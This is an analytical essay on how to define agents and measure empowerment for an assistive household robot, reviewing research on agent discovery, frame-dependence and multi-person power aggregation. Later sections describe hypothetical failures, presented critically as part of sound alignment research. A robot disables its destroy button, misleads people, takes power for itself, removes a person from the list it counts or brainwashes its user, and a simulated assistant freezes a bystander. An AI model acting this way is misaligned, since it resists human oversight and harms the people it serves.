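The same test can resolve some cases that empowerment couldn't. Suppose the model of the wheelchair includes both the command and the motion of the wheel. If the woman learns that turning left now takes her to the kitchen instead of the bedroom, she changes her commands, but the wheel still follows them as before, so the test identifies the command as her decision. The test also distinguishes reaching from a spasm, because a spasm doesn't change when its effects do. If she stops reaching for the lamp switch after learning that it no longer controls the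 lamp, she probably wanted light.

A thermostat by itself fails the test, because if someone converts the heater into a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Likewise, whether the sluice gate counts as an agent depends on whether the modeller includes its engineers. A robot that included them might end up serving the company that made the gate.

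Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm is correct under five assumptions. One is that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way at all. Another is that agents always choose the best available policy, but a woman with strong habits may keep pressing a disconnected switch for weeks. The experiments would also be impractical in her home. The mouse's graph has six variables, counting mechanisms, and 30 possible causal links to check. A model of the household with 20 ordinary variables would have 40 variables, counting mechanisms, and 1,560 possible links. The basic procedure tests each link while holding the other 38 variables at various settings. Faster procedures exist, but they usually need stronger assumptions.

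A more awkward failure arises in an assistance game that Kenton and colleagues consider, in which a person and a robot share one utility. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent, because it identifies agents by what they care about. The more closely a robot's goals matched the woman's, the harder it would be for this method to tell them apart. It would also count the woman and a daughter who wanted exactly the same things as one agent. A robot that maximised the woman's empowerment would at least have a different objective from hers. The algorithm can also miss an agent whose choices affect its own utility only by changing how someone else behaves.

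The results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the graph leaves out a decision, the algorithm labels the next variables it affects as decisions instead. If the model left out the command, the algorithm would label the wheel's motion as the woman's decision. If the model included the nerve signals to her fingers, the algorithm would probably label those signals as the decision instead of the command, since her fingers follow them just as the wheel follows the command. Kenton and colleagues give advice on choosing variables, but no algorithm for it.

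### Trained networks and language models

Kenton and colleagues show that the number of agents found in an AI system can depend on how detailed the graph is. One of their examples is a learning system with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. A graph with all the variables contains two agents, because the actor's goal is to follow the critic's advice and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. A graph with fewer variables contains one agent, whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions correct, but a designer who wanted to measure the system's empowerment would have to choose one.

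They also conclude that a policy trained by reward is generally not an agent once training ends, because it no longer adapts when its actions have different effects. The training process as a whole does adapt, so it counts as an agent.

For language-model agents, the result of this test can depend on how the modeller describes the situation. Suppose such an agent, whose training has ended, reads that the "save" button in a program now deletes files, and it stops pressing the button. If the modeller treats the notice as reporting a change in the mechanism, the agent has switched from one rule to another and passes the test. If the modeller treats the notice as one more observation, the agent does not pass, because it has followed the same rule all along, which was to read any notices and then decide.

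*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes this objection in general terms. It gives an example with the same causal structure as the mouse example, and points out that the algorithm finds an agent only if the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms rather than ordinary variables. It proposes a measure of goal-directedness that doesn't need this distinction and allows for degrees.

### Actions without goals

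The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What someone has to supply | Definition of action | Use of goals | Use in the empowerment formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer and colleagues | Variables, time step, candidate boundaries, a cost for size | None | None | Supplies a boundary only |
| Biehl and Polani | Variables, their probabilities, a rule for choosing entities | A change that the surroundings couldn't predict | None so far | Possible if the entity always occupies the same variables |
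| Doubrovinski | Cells, their rule, the possible interventions, thresholds | None | None | Supplies regions only |
| Markov blankets | Variables and a model of how they interact | Part of the blanket, once someone separates it from perception | Not needed to find the boundary | Possible after that separation |
| Kenton and colleagues | Variables, mechanisms, the possible interventions | A variable whose rule adapts to its effects | Assumed to exist, then identified | Possible once someone chooses the outcome and horizon |

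Biehl and Polani define actions without mentioning goals, but their definition includes spasms and faulty motors. They hope that a later account of goals will exclude these. Of the five methods in the table, only Kenton and colleagues' can distinguish reaching from a spasm, and it does so by checking whether the movement depends on what it achieves. So none of the five defines actions in the everyday sense while avoiding goals.

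The test still depends on the woman's goals, but the robot doesn't have to know them in advance. Its model does have to include something she cares about, or something that leads to it. Suppose she presses a switch because she likes the click, and the model includes only the lamp. Rewiring the lamp wouldn't change whether she presses the switch, so the test would class her pressing as a mere movement. The designer therefore has to guess what might matter to her when choosing variables and experiments.

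The test also reveals some of her goals, which is awkward because empowerment is meant to work without them. But the robot may need to learn only a few. If she moves a cup of tea closer with her right hand, and would move the hand differently if that same movement pushed the tea away, the robot has good evidence that she controls the hand. It can then count the hand's movements among her actions even when she wants something else.

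## Whether being an agent depends on the observer's description

Each of these methods could give a different answer if the modeller chose different variables, entities or experiments. A better method might remove that dependence. But the dependence may be unavoidable, because there may be no single correct answer about which things are agents.

### Four conditions and four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is no such answer. They are the same group that defined plasticity as the counterpart of empowerment. Their starting point is an account of agency with four conditions, which they take largely from Barandiaran and colleagues. To check each condition, an observer first has to make a choice:

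| Condition | What it requires | What the observer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where the boundary runs |
| Source of action | The system originates what it does | Which causal variables to include |
| Normativity | Goals or norms regulate what the system does | What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal |
| Adaptivity | The system adjusts its behaviour in light of its goals | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting |

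The four choices make up a reference frame. To illustrate the choice of boundary, Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity.

To illustrate the source of an action, they compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. One could describe falling over as the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. They rely here on Kenton and colleagues, who say that the result of their test for agents depends on which variables the model includes.

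Goals are too easy to attribute to serve as a test of agency. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be described as wanting 20°C. Any behaviour also fits a reward that is always zero, because every action is then equally good. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on the description. A machine that follows a fixed rule pairing each input with an output adapts in the sense that its output varies with its input, but it never changes in the sense that the same input always produces the same output.

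### Where the argument can be resisted

Abel and colleagues call the observer's choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that whether something is an agent depends on those choices. Some choices could still be better than others. A train passenger's speed also depends on whether one measures it from the carriage or from the track, but an exact rule converts one figure into the other. The paper gives no such rule for agency. It describes its argument as purely philosophical and leaves a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to future work.

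The paper acknowledges that the boundary may also be a different kind of choice from the others. "Is the woman an agent?" and "Is the woman with her wheelchair an agent?" are two questions, and each could have one correct answer. A suitcase weighs more with a coat in it, but this doesn't make weight depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues reply that the other conditions depend on a frame anyway. Even if both questions have objective answers, the designer of an assistant robot still has to decide which of the two agents it should serve.

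The point about goals is strongest when the observer can only watch. An experimenter could warm the room with a second heater and see whether the thermostat responds, which would rule out many of the goals that fit its past behaviour. Abel and colleagues note that behaviour underdetermines rewards "without intervention". They also limit their claims to "nearly all" or "many" systems, and to cases where plausible frames disagree. Hardly any useful frame would make the curtain an agent and the woman not, so frame-dependence could be real without changing the answer in many everyday cases.

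### Comparing goal-directed and mechanical descriptions

Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict from the thing's construction and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

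*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation. It begins with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so the physical description is better. A mechanical description of the part of the program AlphaGo that picks Go moves would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is borderline because both descriptions are about equally simple. The sluice gate would be borderline for the same reason.

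If the observer starts out undecided, the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the recorded behaviour under the goal-directed descriptions, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. D is the same average for the mechanical descriptions. If G is 1 in 1,000 and D is 1 in 9,000, the probability that the system is an agent is 90%.

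Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four balloons. Mechanical descriptions made each move depend on the previous move and on what was directly in front. Goal-directed descriptions had the triangle head for a balloon by the shortest route, with some mistakes. Their reported likelihoods imply these odds:

| Path | Better description | Odds in its favour |
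|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Mechanical | About 290 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Goal-directed | About 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Goal-directed | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Mechanical | About 12 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if goals cannot change | Mechanical | About a trillion to 1 |
| The same path, if goals can change | Goal-directed | About 700 trillion to 1 |

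The method recognises an agent even when the agent takes a poor route. But the last two rows describe the same path, and the verdict reverses when the observer allows for a change of goal, with extremely high confidence both times. The verdict also depends on the list of goals. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as mechanical, but "staying near walls" was not one of the four goals on the list.

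The observer also has to decide how much to penalise complicated descriptions. Orseau and colleagues point out that if the observer penalises mechanical descriptions for the computing time they need, but doesn't penalise goal-directed ones for the time their planning takes, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest an extra penalty on goals to compensate, but the observer would have to choose its size.

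This method has two further drawbacks for the household robot. It assumes a "clearly identified system" whose inputs and outputs are already known, so the robot can't use it to work out where the woman ends and her surroundings begin. It also requires the robot to infer which goals would explain her movements, and empowerment was meant to make that inference unnecessary.

### A table of choices

In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) offer a notation for all the possible divisions between agent and environment, and for the relationships between those divisions. They don't try to find the right one. A Cartesian frame has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world, a · e, for each option a and state e. The name reflects the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment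 and can freely choose any of its options.

For example, a frame for the woman and the kitchen door could look like this, with her options in the rows and the door's states in the columns:

| | Door open | Door shut |
|---|---|---|
| Drive forward | Kitchen | Living room |
| Stay | Living room | Living room |

Swapping rows and columns gives another valid frame, in which the door is the agent and the woman is its environment. This particular table stays the same after the swap. If the door is open half the time and she can't tell in advance, her action channel has the same probabilities as the faulty call button, so her empowerment is 0.322 bits. If she drives forward half the time, the door's empowerment over where she ends up is also 0.322 bits. These probabilities are an addition to the frame, since Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability to future work.

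Several operations turn one frame into another:

- Committing removes some of the agent's options. A driver who rules out the country road becomes an agent with one row fewer.
- Externalising moves some of the agent's choices into the environment. To a single player, the rest of the team is part of the environment.
- Coarsening describes the resulting worlds in less detail. Options that now always lead to the same results count as one option.

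Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate coarsening with someone who may get an apple, an orange or chocolate. They replace each snack with how much the person enjoys it, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. This removes the difference between apples and oranges and reduces four states of the environment to two. In this example the person's values determine which outcomes count as the same, so a designer couldn't simplify the world this way without knowing those values.

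The Cartesian frames paper connects coarsening to a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. People make decisions using a simplified picture of the world, and nothing guarantees that the best option in that picture would still be best in a more detailed one. Cartesian frames make this problem easier to state, but they don't provide the guarantee or single out one frame as correct.

### Plasticity and the limit on having both

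The symmetry between agent and environment also underlies plasticity, the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. Abel and colleagues define it with Massey's directed information. If the agent acts first, its plasticity over n steps in a particular environment is

Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. Each term measures how much the observations so far reveal about the next action to someone who already knows the earlier actions. Abel and colleagues extend the definition to any two stretches of time, so one could measure how much this morning's observations influence this afternoon's actions. An agent that follows a fixed script has zero plasticity. So does one that acts completely at random.

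The environment in these definitions can be another agent. When Alice and Bob play poker, each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. The same applies to the woman and her robot, so the transfer empowerment that Salge and Polani wanted robots to maximise is roughly the robot's plasticity towards the person.

The two quantities compete. The influence of actions on observations and the influence of observations on actions add up to the total information that the two sequences share. Over the same n steps, therefore,

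empowerment + plasticity ≤ n log₂ k

where k is the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. With two of each, ten steps allow at most 10 bits altogether. (The formula in the paper counts one step too few, because it gives the length of a period from step a to step b as b − a, though both ends are included.)

Abel and colleagues illustrate the limit with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at the far left, the light goes on and off at random, so the mouse can learn from it but not control it. In the room at the far right, the lever completely controls the light, so the mouse can learn nothing from it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something from it.

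Sensorimotor AI's report of Abel's talk says he stressed that the trade-off does not hold at every point, since an agent with little of either can gain one without losing the other. The limit also concerns how a particular agent actually behaves. The woman can have high empowerment in the original sense while spending her day responding to events around her. An assistant that maximised the influence she actually exercises would be more likely to reach the limit, and might do so by making her surroundings less surprising to her.

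These definitions assume a fixed interface, and they also assume that both sides could have behaved differently. They give odd results when one side could not. In an environment with no randomness, every agent has zero plasticity, because its observations can be worked out from its actions. If a modeller describes the woman's house in such detail that nothing in it is random, her plasticity is zero, even though she watches where she is going and steers around the furniture. Abel and colleagues speculate that an agent is anything with both plasticity and empowerment. By that definition she is not an agent in this model, though she would be in a rougher one that treated some events as random. They suggest avoiding this by measuring changes in an agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions.

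### One woman, two rankings

Frame-dependence matters because different reasonable frames can lead an assistant to do different things. The wheelchair's controller and wheel were one example, and another arises inside the woman's own mind.

Suppose she has been afraid of the garden since a fall there, and she never goes out. She can reach eight places in the living room. The robot has time either to clear the garden path, which leads to 12 more places, or to open the kitchen door, which leads to eight more. One frame treats the fear as part of her, so the garden is an option that she turns down. The other externalises the fear, which then stops her at the back door as a locked gate would. Her empowerment, in bits, would be:

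| | Fear is part of her | Fear is part of her environment |
|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Robot clears the garden path | 4.32 | 3 |
| Robot opens the kitchen door | 4 | 4 |

With the fear inside the boundary, the robot should clear the path. With the fear outside, it should open the kitchen door.

### Choosing a frame

**Choosing the frame that predicts best** requires fewer value judgements than the other replies, though someone still has to decide which behaviour is worth predicting. But both frames predict that the woman will stay indoors, so her past behaviour can't decide between them. An experiment might, such as having her granddaughter wait at the gate. If the woman goes out to meet her, the fear is something she weighs against other things. If she freezes at the door, it works more like an obstacle. As in *Discovering Agents*, the experiment depends on knowing something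 she wants. Good prediction is also a weak reason to serve something. Even if a household were easiest to predict as a single unit, it wouldn't follow that the robot should serve the household instead of the woman.

**One option is to require agreement across frames.** Opening the kitchen door is better than doing nothing in both frames, so the robot can safely open it. The frames disagree about whether the garden path would be even better. A cautious rule that compares each option's worst result would choose the kitchen, because its worst result is 4 bits and the garden's is 3. A rule that averages the two frames would choose the garden only if the frame that places the fear inside her had more than about 76% of the weight. If no frame is correct, these weights can't be probabilities that a frame is correct, so they have to express how much each frame should matter, which is a value judgement.

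Someone also has to decide which frames to include. In the frame where the kitchen door is the agent, wedging it open reduces its empowerment to zero, so the frames would no longer all favour helping the woman into the kitchen. Leaving out the door's frame because people matter and doors don't is surely right, but it is also a value judgement.

A designer could fix the frame by convention, declaring that the agent is the woman's whole body and mind, including her fears. The rule would be public, and the robot would apply it consistently. But unlike the choice between feet and metres, this convention determines whether the robot clears the path or opens the door, so whoever sets it is making a value judgement about which kind of help is better. The woman could set it herself by telling the robot whether she regards the fear as her own view or as something that gets in her way. The robot would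 then need to know one thing about her values, though not what she wants to do in the garden.

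## Whose empowerment counts when people share a world and change over time

The robot can start helping the woman once its designer has defined the boundary between her and her environment and the actions she can take. But she shares the house with her daughter, and moving a cupboard out of one person's way may put it in the other's way. The designer therefore also has to specify whose empowerment counts and what the robot should do when helping one person hinders another.

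### One person's choices as another's noise

Suppose two switches control the lamp in the hall, one downstairs by the woman and one upstairs by her daughter. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. If the daughter never touches hers, the woman can choose whether the lamp is on, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment. If the daughter keeps setting hers at random, the lamp is on half the time whatever the woman does, so the woman has 0 bits, even though her switch still works.

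Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, calls this interference. The woman's action channel averages over what her daughter might do:

p(r|a) = Σ p(b) p(r|a, b)

Here a is the woman's action, b is her daughter's, and r is the result. The daughter's habits, p(b), affect the woman's channel just as a loose contact would. If the daughter's switch is up one time in ten, the woman has 0.53 bits of empowerment. If the woman can see her daughter's setting before she acts, she has 1 bit again, because she can adjust her own action to it.

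Two people can also have control together that neither has alone. When both switches are set at random, neither setting alone carries any information about the lamp, but together they determine it, so the pair has 1 bit of control. In another of Capdepuy's channels, the result follows the agents' choices when they agree and is random when they don't, like two people who toss a coin if they can't agree on a film. Together, the agents control 0.5 bits of the result if they choose independently and 1 bit if they coordinate.

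One agent's action can also leave the world in a state that limits what the other can do next. Capdepuy gives two examples:

- **The bathroom.** Two agents stand outside a bathroom that has room for one. While it is empty, each can go in or stay out, so each has 1 bit. Once one goes in, that agent still has 1 bit, because it can come out again, but the other has none. Both have a choice only while both stay outside. Yet an agent that considers only itself does best inside, where the other can't take its bit away.
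- **The well.** An agent that climbs into a well can't get out without help, so it has 0 bits. The agent at the top has 1 bit, since it can pull the other out or not. It would still have 1 bit after a rescue, so it gains nothing by helping.

If a woman's daughter got locked in the cellar, a robot that maximised only the woman's empowerment would let the daughter out only if doing so gave the woman more options.

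### Helping a user at a bystander's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often an assistant that serves one person reduces someone else's control. They simulated grids of 25 cells containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user and can move boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another learned to help the user reach the current goal.

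To measure the bystander's loss, they compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant that acts at random:

D = J(reference) − J(trained)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over a 50-step episode, with later steps counting slightly less. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The estimate at each step assumes that everyone moves at random for three steps and measures how much an agent's first move reveals about where it ends up. The estimate therefore describes what the agent's surroundings allow, not how the agent behaves.

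Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The percentages of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment were:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

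The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. An assistant that pursued the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the two people came close, perhaps because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved randomly, which may have removed the reason to freeze anyone. More capable assistants were not always worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

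The bystander could lose control without being frozen. An assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because the user had no use for that corner.

The third case counts as disempowerment only because the reference is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. Compared with an assistant that was switched off, the bystander lost nothing. The designer's choice of reference therefore determines whether failing to help someone counts as disempowering them.

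Yang and colleagues also prove that an assistant disempowers the bystander if it helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the bystander's losses to exceed any gains elsewhere. This is close to simple arithmetic, but the experiments support its main implication, that disempowerment depends on the assistant's choices as well as the layout. The percentages may not carry over to other settings, because the program that generated the layouts put boxes around the user and tried to keep the others off the bystander's path. Moving boxes could therefore help the user more than the bystander. The percentages also measure how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much.

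The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 110 further layouts, where each person had to fetch a key before entering the goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, an assistant that maximised the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals as a result, but the user reached fewer. The assistant also had to know what the bystander could do, which is harder when the bystander is a stranger. Yang and colleagues add that nothing in the data determines how much weight each person should get.

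### A formula for many people

A plain sum is indifferent to who has the power, since 3 bits for the woman and 1 for her daughter count the same as 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham want a robot to prefer the equal division. They start from individual power, their measure of how well a person could attain many possible goals, and propose the following axioms for combining several people's power into one score:

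1. The score depends only on how much power individuals have, not on which individual has which amount.
2. It rises, without jumps, whenever anyone's power rises.
3. If someone has the same power in two situations, that person doesn't affect which of the two scores higher.
4. Adding a person with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged.
5. Delaying everyone's goals equally doesn't change how situations rank.
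6. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the score, provided the first doesn't end up with less than the second.
7. Some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up.
8. If there is only one person, power in two unrelated parts of life adds up.

They prove that these axioms lead to one formula, and that either of the sixth and seventh could be left out:

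P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

I is a person's individual power in bits, and the sum runs over everyone on the list. The exponent ξ (xi) determines how strongly the score favours those with the least power. The proof allows any value above zero, so 1 is permitted, and Heitzig and Potham used it in the 2025 version of their work. With an exponent of 1, the scores for some small households are:

| Individual power | Sum | Score |
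|---|---|---|
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625 | 0.68 |
| 2 bits each for two people | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 bits each for three people | 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.75 | 0.42 |

The exponent also determines how well the formula protects a person's last choice. With an exponent of 1, a robot that took the woman from 1 bit to 0 could never make up for it by giving more to one other person who already had at least 1 bit, but it could do so by raising two other people from 1 bit to a little over 2 bits each. For her loss to outweigh any gains to a million people who start with 1 bit each, the exponent would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

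A second formula combines the scores over time:

L = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵘ⁻ᵗ 2^(−ηP(u)) )^ρ ]

P(u) is the score at time u, t is the present, and γ discounts the future. A higher η (eta) favours spreading power evenly over time, and a higher ρ (rho) penalises uncertainty. The axioms for this step also permit formulas that are indifferent to inequality over time or favour it. Heitzig and Potham chose the version they wanted the robot to follow. The robot takes actions with a high L more often, but not always, in case the formula has missed something important about power.

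### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to divide money equally if each pound adds the same number of bits to a person's power. It would give all of a resource to one person only if small amounts are of little use, as with an electric wheelchair. They also expect it to follow social norms that help most people attain their goals, and to be especially reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others. They offer these as hypotheses, without a formal analysis.

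In one simplified analysis, the robot controls whether people can pause or destroy it. It would usually disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It would leave the pause button working except if it expected people to use the buttons too often or if its help made too large a difference.

Some of the predictions are less welcome. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. It might also gain more power than it gives to anyone else, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call these effects undesirable, because the robot would cause them only when doing so raised the score for people. But a woman the robot misled about her daughter would have good reason to object even if the score rose.

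Their work offers little experimental evidence for any of this. The 2025 version includes a simulation in which a robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way in all five training runs. The robot had only one person to help, so the simulation didn't test how the formula treats several people. Heitzig and Potham say that they have not studied how people affect one another's power, and that questions about population ethics and "who counts as human" are likely to arise in large settings.

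### A longer list lowers the score

Those questions already arise in a household of three. In the table above, adding a third person with 2 bits lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.42, though nobody lost anything. Any newcomer with limited power lowers it. If the robot updated its list as people came and went, it would have a reason to discourage the daughter from having a baby. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He writes that an AI serving a narrowly defined group might try to end reproduction, and he expects the problem to shrink as the group gets broader.

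The effect of a death on the score also depends on who is on the list. Suppose one of the three people dies. If she stays on the list with 0 bits, the score falls from 0.42 to −0.58, so the robot has a strong reason to keep her alive. If the designer removes the dead from the list, the score rises to 1.00. Averaging over people instead of summing would avoid penalising a newcomer who has as much power as everyone else, but it would break the fourth axiom, because a person with unlimited power would raise the average.

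Time raises the same difficulty. With no discounting and all exponents set to 1, a person with 2 bits at each of three moments scores 0.42, but the same person scores 1.00 if the history stops after two moments. The robot could therefore raise its score by ending the history early, unless the designer makes every future in its model equally long and keeps counting people after they die. These results follow from the formulas, but Heitzig and Potham don't predict this behaviour, since their model starts from a given set of humans.

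A robot that could edit its own list would be more dangerous still. If the woman has 3 bits of empowerment and her daughter has 1, removing the daughter from the list raises the score from 0.68 to 3.00, a larger increase than the robot is likely to achieve by helping them. Steven Byrnes describes a similar failure in his comments on Cannell's essay. Someone who finds the thought of a helpless person unpleasant can help that person, avoid thinking about them, or stop counting them among those who matter. Byrnes doesn't see how to make an AI reliably choose to help.

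### Companies, copies and turtles

Cannell thinks agents exist at different levels. He counts organisations as agents, and also the two halves of a brain, which normally work together closely enough to form one agent but can act as separate agents in patients whose connection between them has been cut. Asked whether an AI would empower animals, the dead or the earth, he answers "maybe yes", depending on how broadly it recognises agents. He thinks agency is fairly easy to recognise. Byrnes replies that he has no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. One could calculate the turtle's channel capacity, but that wouldn't determine how much of the woman's time and money the robot should give the turtle.

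Groups pose a different problem, because their members may already be counted as individuals. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define the collective power of every possible group and base the score on all of these. This would capture the bit of control over the hall lamp that the woman and her daughter have only as a pair. But ten people form 1,023 groups, including groups of one. If a designer included only recognised groups, such as families and companies, someone who belonged to many would count more than someone who belonged to few.

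An experiment like those in *Discovering Agents* could show that the company that makes the robot is an agent, but not that the robot should take away any of the woman's options to give the company more. The empowerment of her daughter and of the company's owners might already count, and counting the company's as well would give the owners a second share.

If the designer included AI systems on the list, people could easily manipulate it by making copies. Suppose someone ran a thousand copies of one system, each with 1 bit. With an exponent of 1, the copies would contribute 500 to the sum and a woman with 1 bit would contribute 0.5, so the robot would put nearly all its effort into the copies. Counting the copies as a single agent would prevent this, but would be hard to justify once they had separate experiences and different tasks.

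The same choice affects people if it ever becomes possible to copy a mind. Cannell says he might like to split and merge in the distant future. If a person with 2 bits split into two people with 2 bits each, the score would fall from 2.00 to 1.00, so the robot would oppose the split unless it counted them as one person.

### A more ambitious woman on Tuesday

Even if the robot counts only the woman's empowerment, it has to recognise her in the futures it predicts. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* presents this as a safeguard. To calculate someone's empowerment over time, an AI must find the same agent in each future state, so the calculation assumes that the agent continues to exist.

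Byrnes tests this by comparing two things an AI could do on a Monday. In the first case, it gathers resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday to use for the rest of her life. In the second, it brainwashes her into being more power-hungry, so she gathers more resources herself from Tuesday on. The first is good and the second is bad, but he doesn't see how the formula would distinguish them.

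Altering the woman's desires doesn't directly change her empowerment by the original measure. But a robot that plans beyond Monday has to predict what she will do, and she will probably acquire more options if it makes her power-hungry. Brainwashing her scores the same as the other plan if both leave her with 5 bits, and higher if it leaves her with 5.1.

Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people would, almost by definition, be better at producing wealth for her directly than at turning her into someone who could produce it. That may be true, but the AI could do both. Other parts of his essay also weaken the reply. He considers using "clever words" to influence people towards greater future empowerment a fairly easy gain, and he expects that people's minds could eventually become the limit on their empowerment, at which point the AI would try to change them. He expects such changes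 to be in people's long-term interest, but this assumes that they should want more empowerment, which is the point in dispute.

The appeal to identity helps only if the robot has a rule for recognising the woman on Tuesday, and each plausible rule has a cost:

- If she is the same person as long as she has the same body and memories, the brainwashed woman qualifies, and the robot may go ahead.
- If she must also keep the same desires, brainwashing ends her existence and reduces her empowerment to zero. But so would falling in love, or getting over her fear of the garden.
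- If she survives only the changes she would accept after thinking them over, the robot can distinguish brainwashing from therapy. But it then needs to know what she values, and which kinds of persuasion leave her free to think.

Heitzig and Potham's measure counts every goal a person might have, so replacing one of her desires with another doesn't change her measured power. A robot using this measure therefore has no direct reason either to change what she wants or to leave it alone.

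### Where facts run out

Experiments and observation can answer part of each question about the list, though not the same part each time:

| Question | What facts can settle | What needs a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot disempower the daughter? | What she could do with each version of the robot | Which version to compare it with |
| Should she lose some power so that others gain more? | How much each person would gain or lose | The exponent |
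| Does a company belong on the list? | Whether it adapts when its actions have different effects | Whether its power matters apart from its members' |
| Are two copies one agent or two? | Whether they share experiences or act separately | How much weight each copy gets |
| Is she the same woman on Tuesday? | What happened to her body, memories and desires, and how | Which changes she can undergo and still be the person to serve |

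The woman could make some of these judgements herself. On Monday she might tell the robot that it may remind her to do her exercises but must not try to make her more ambitious. She has less authority over whether her daughter counts, because the daughter would be the one harmed by being left out. And if someone else makes the woman more ambitious overnight, she may tell the robot on Tuesday to ignore Monday's instructions, and it will have to decide which day's instructions to obey.
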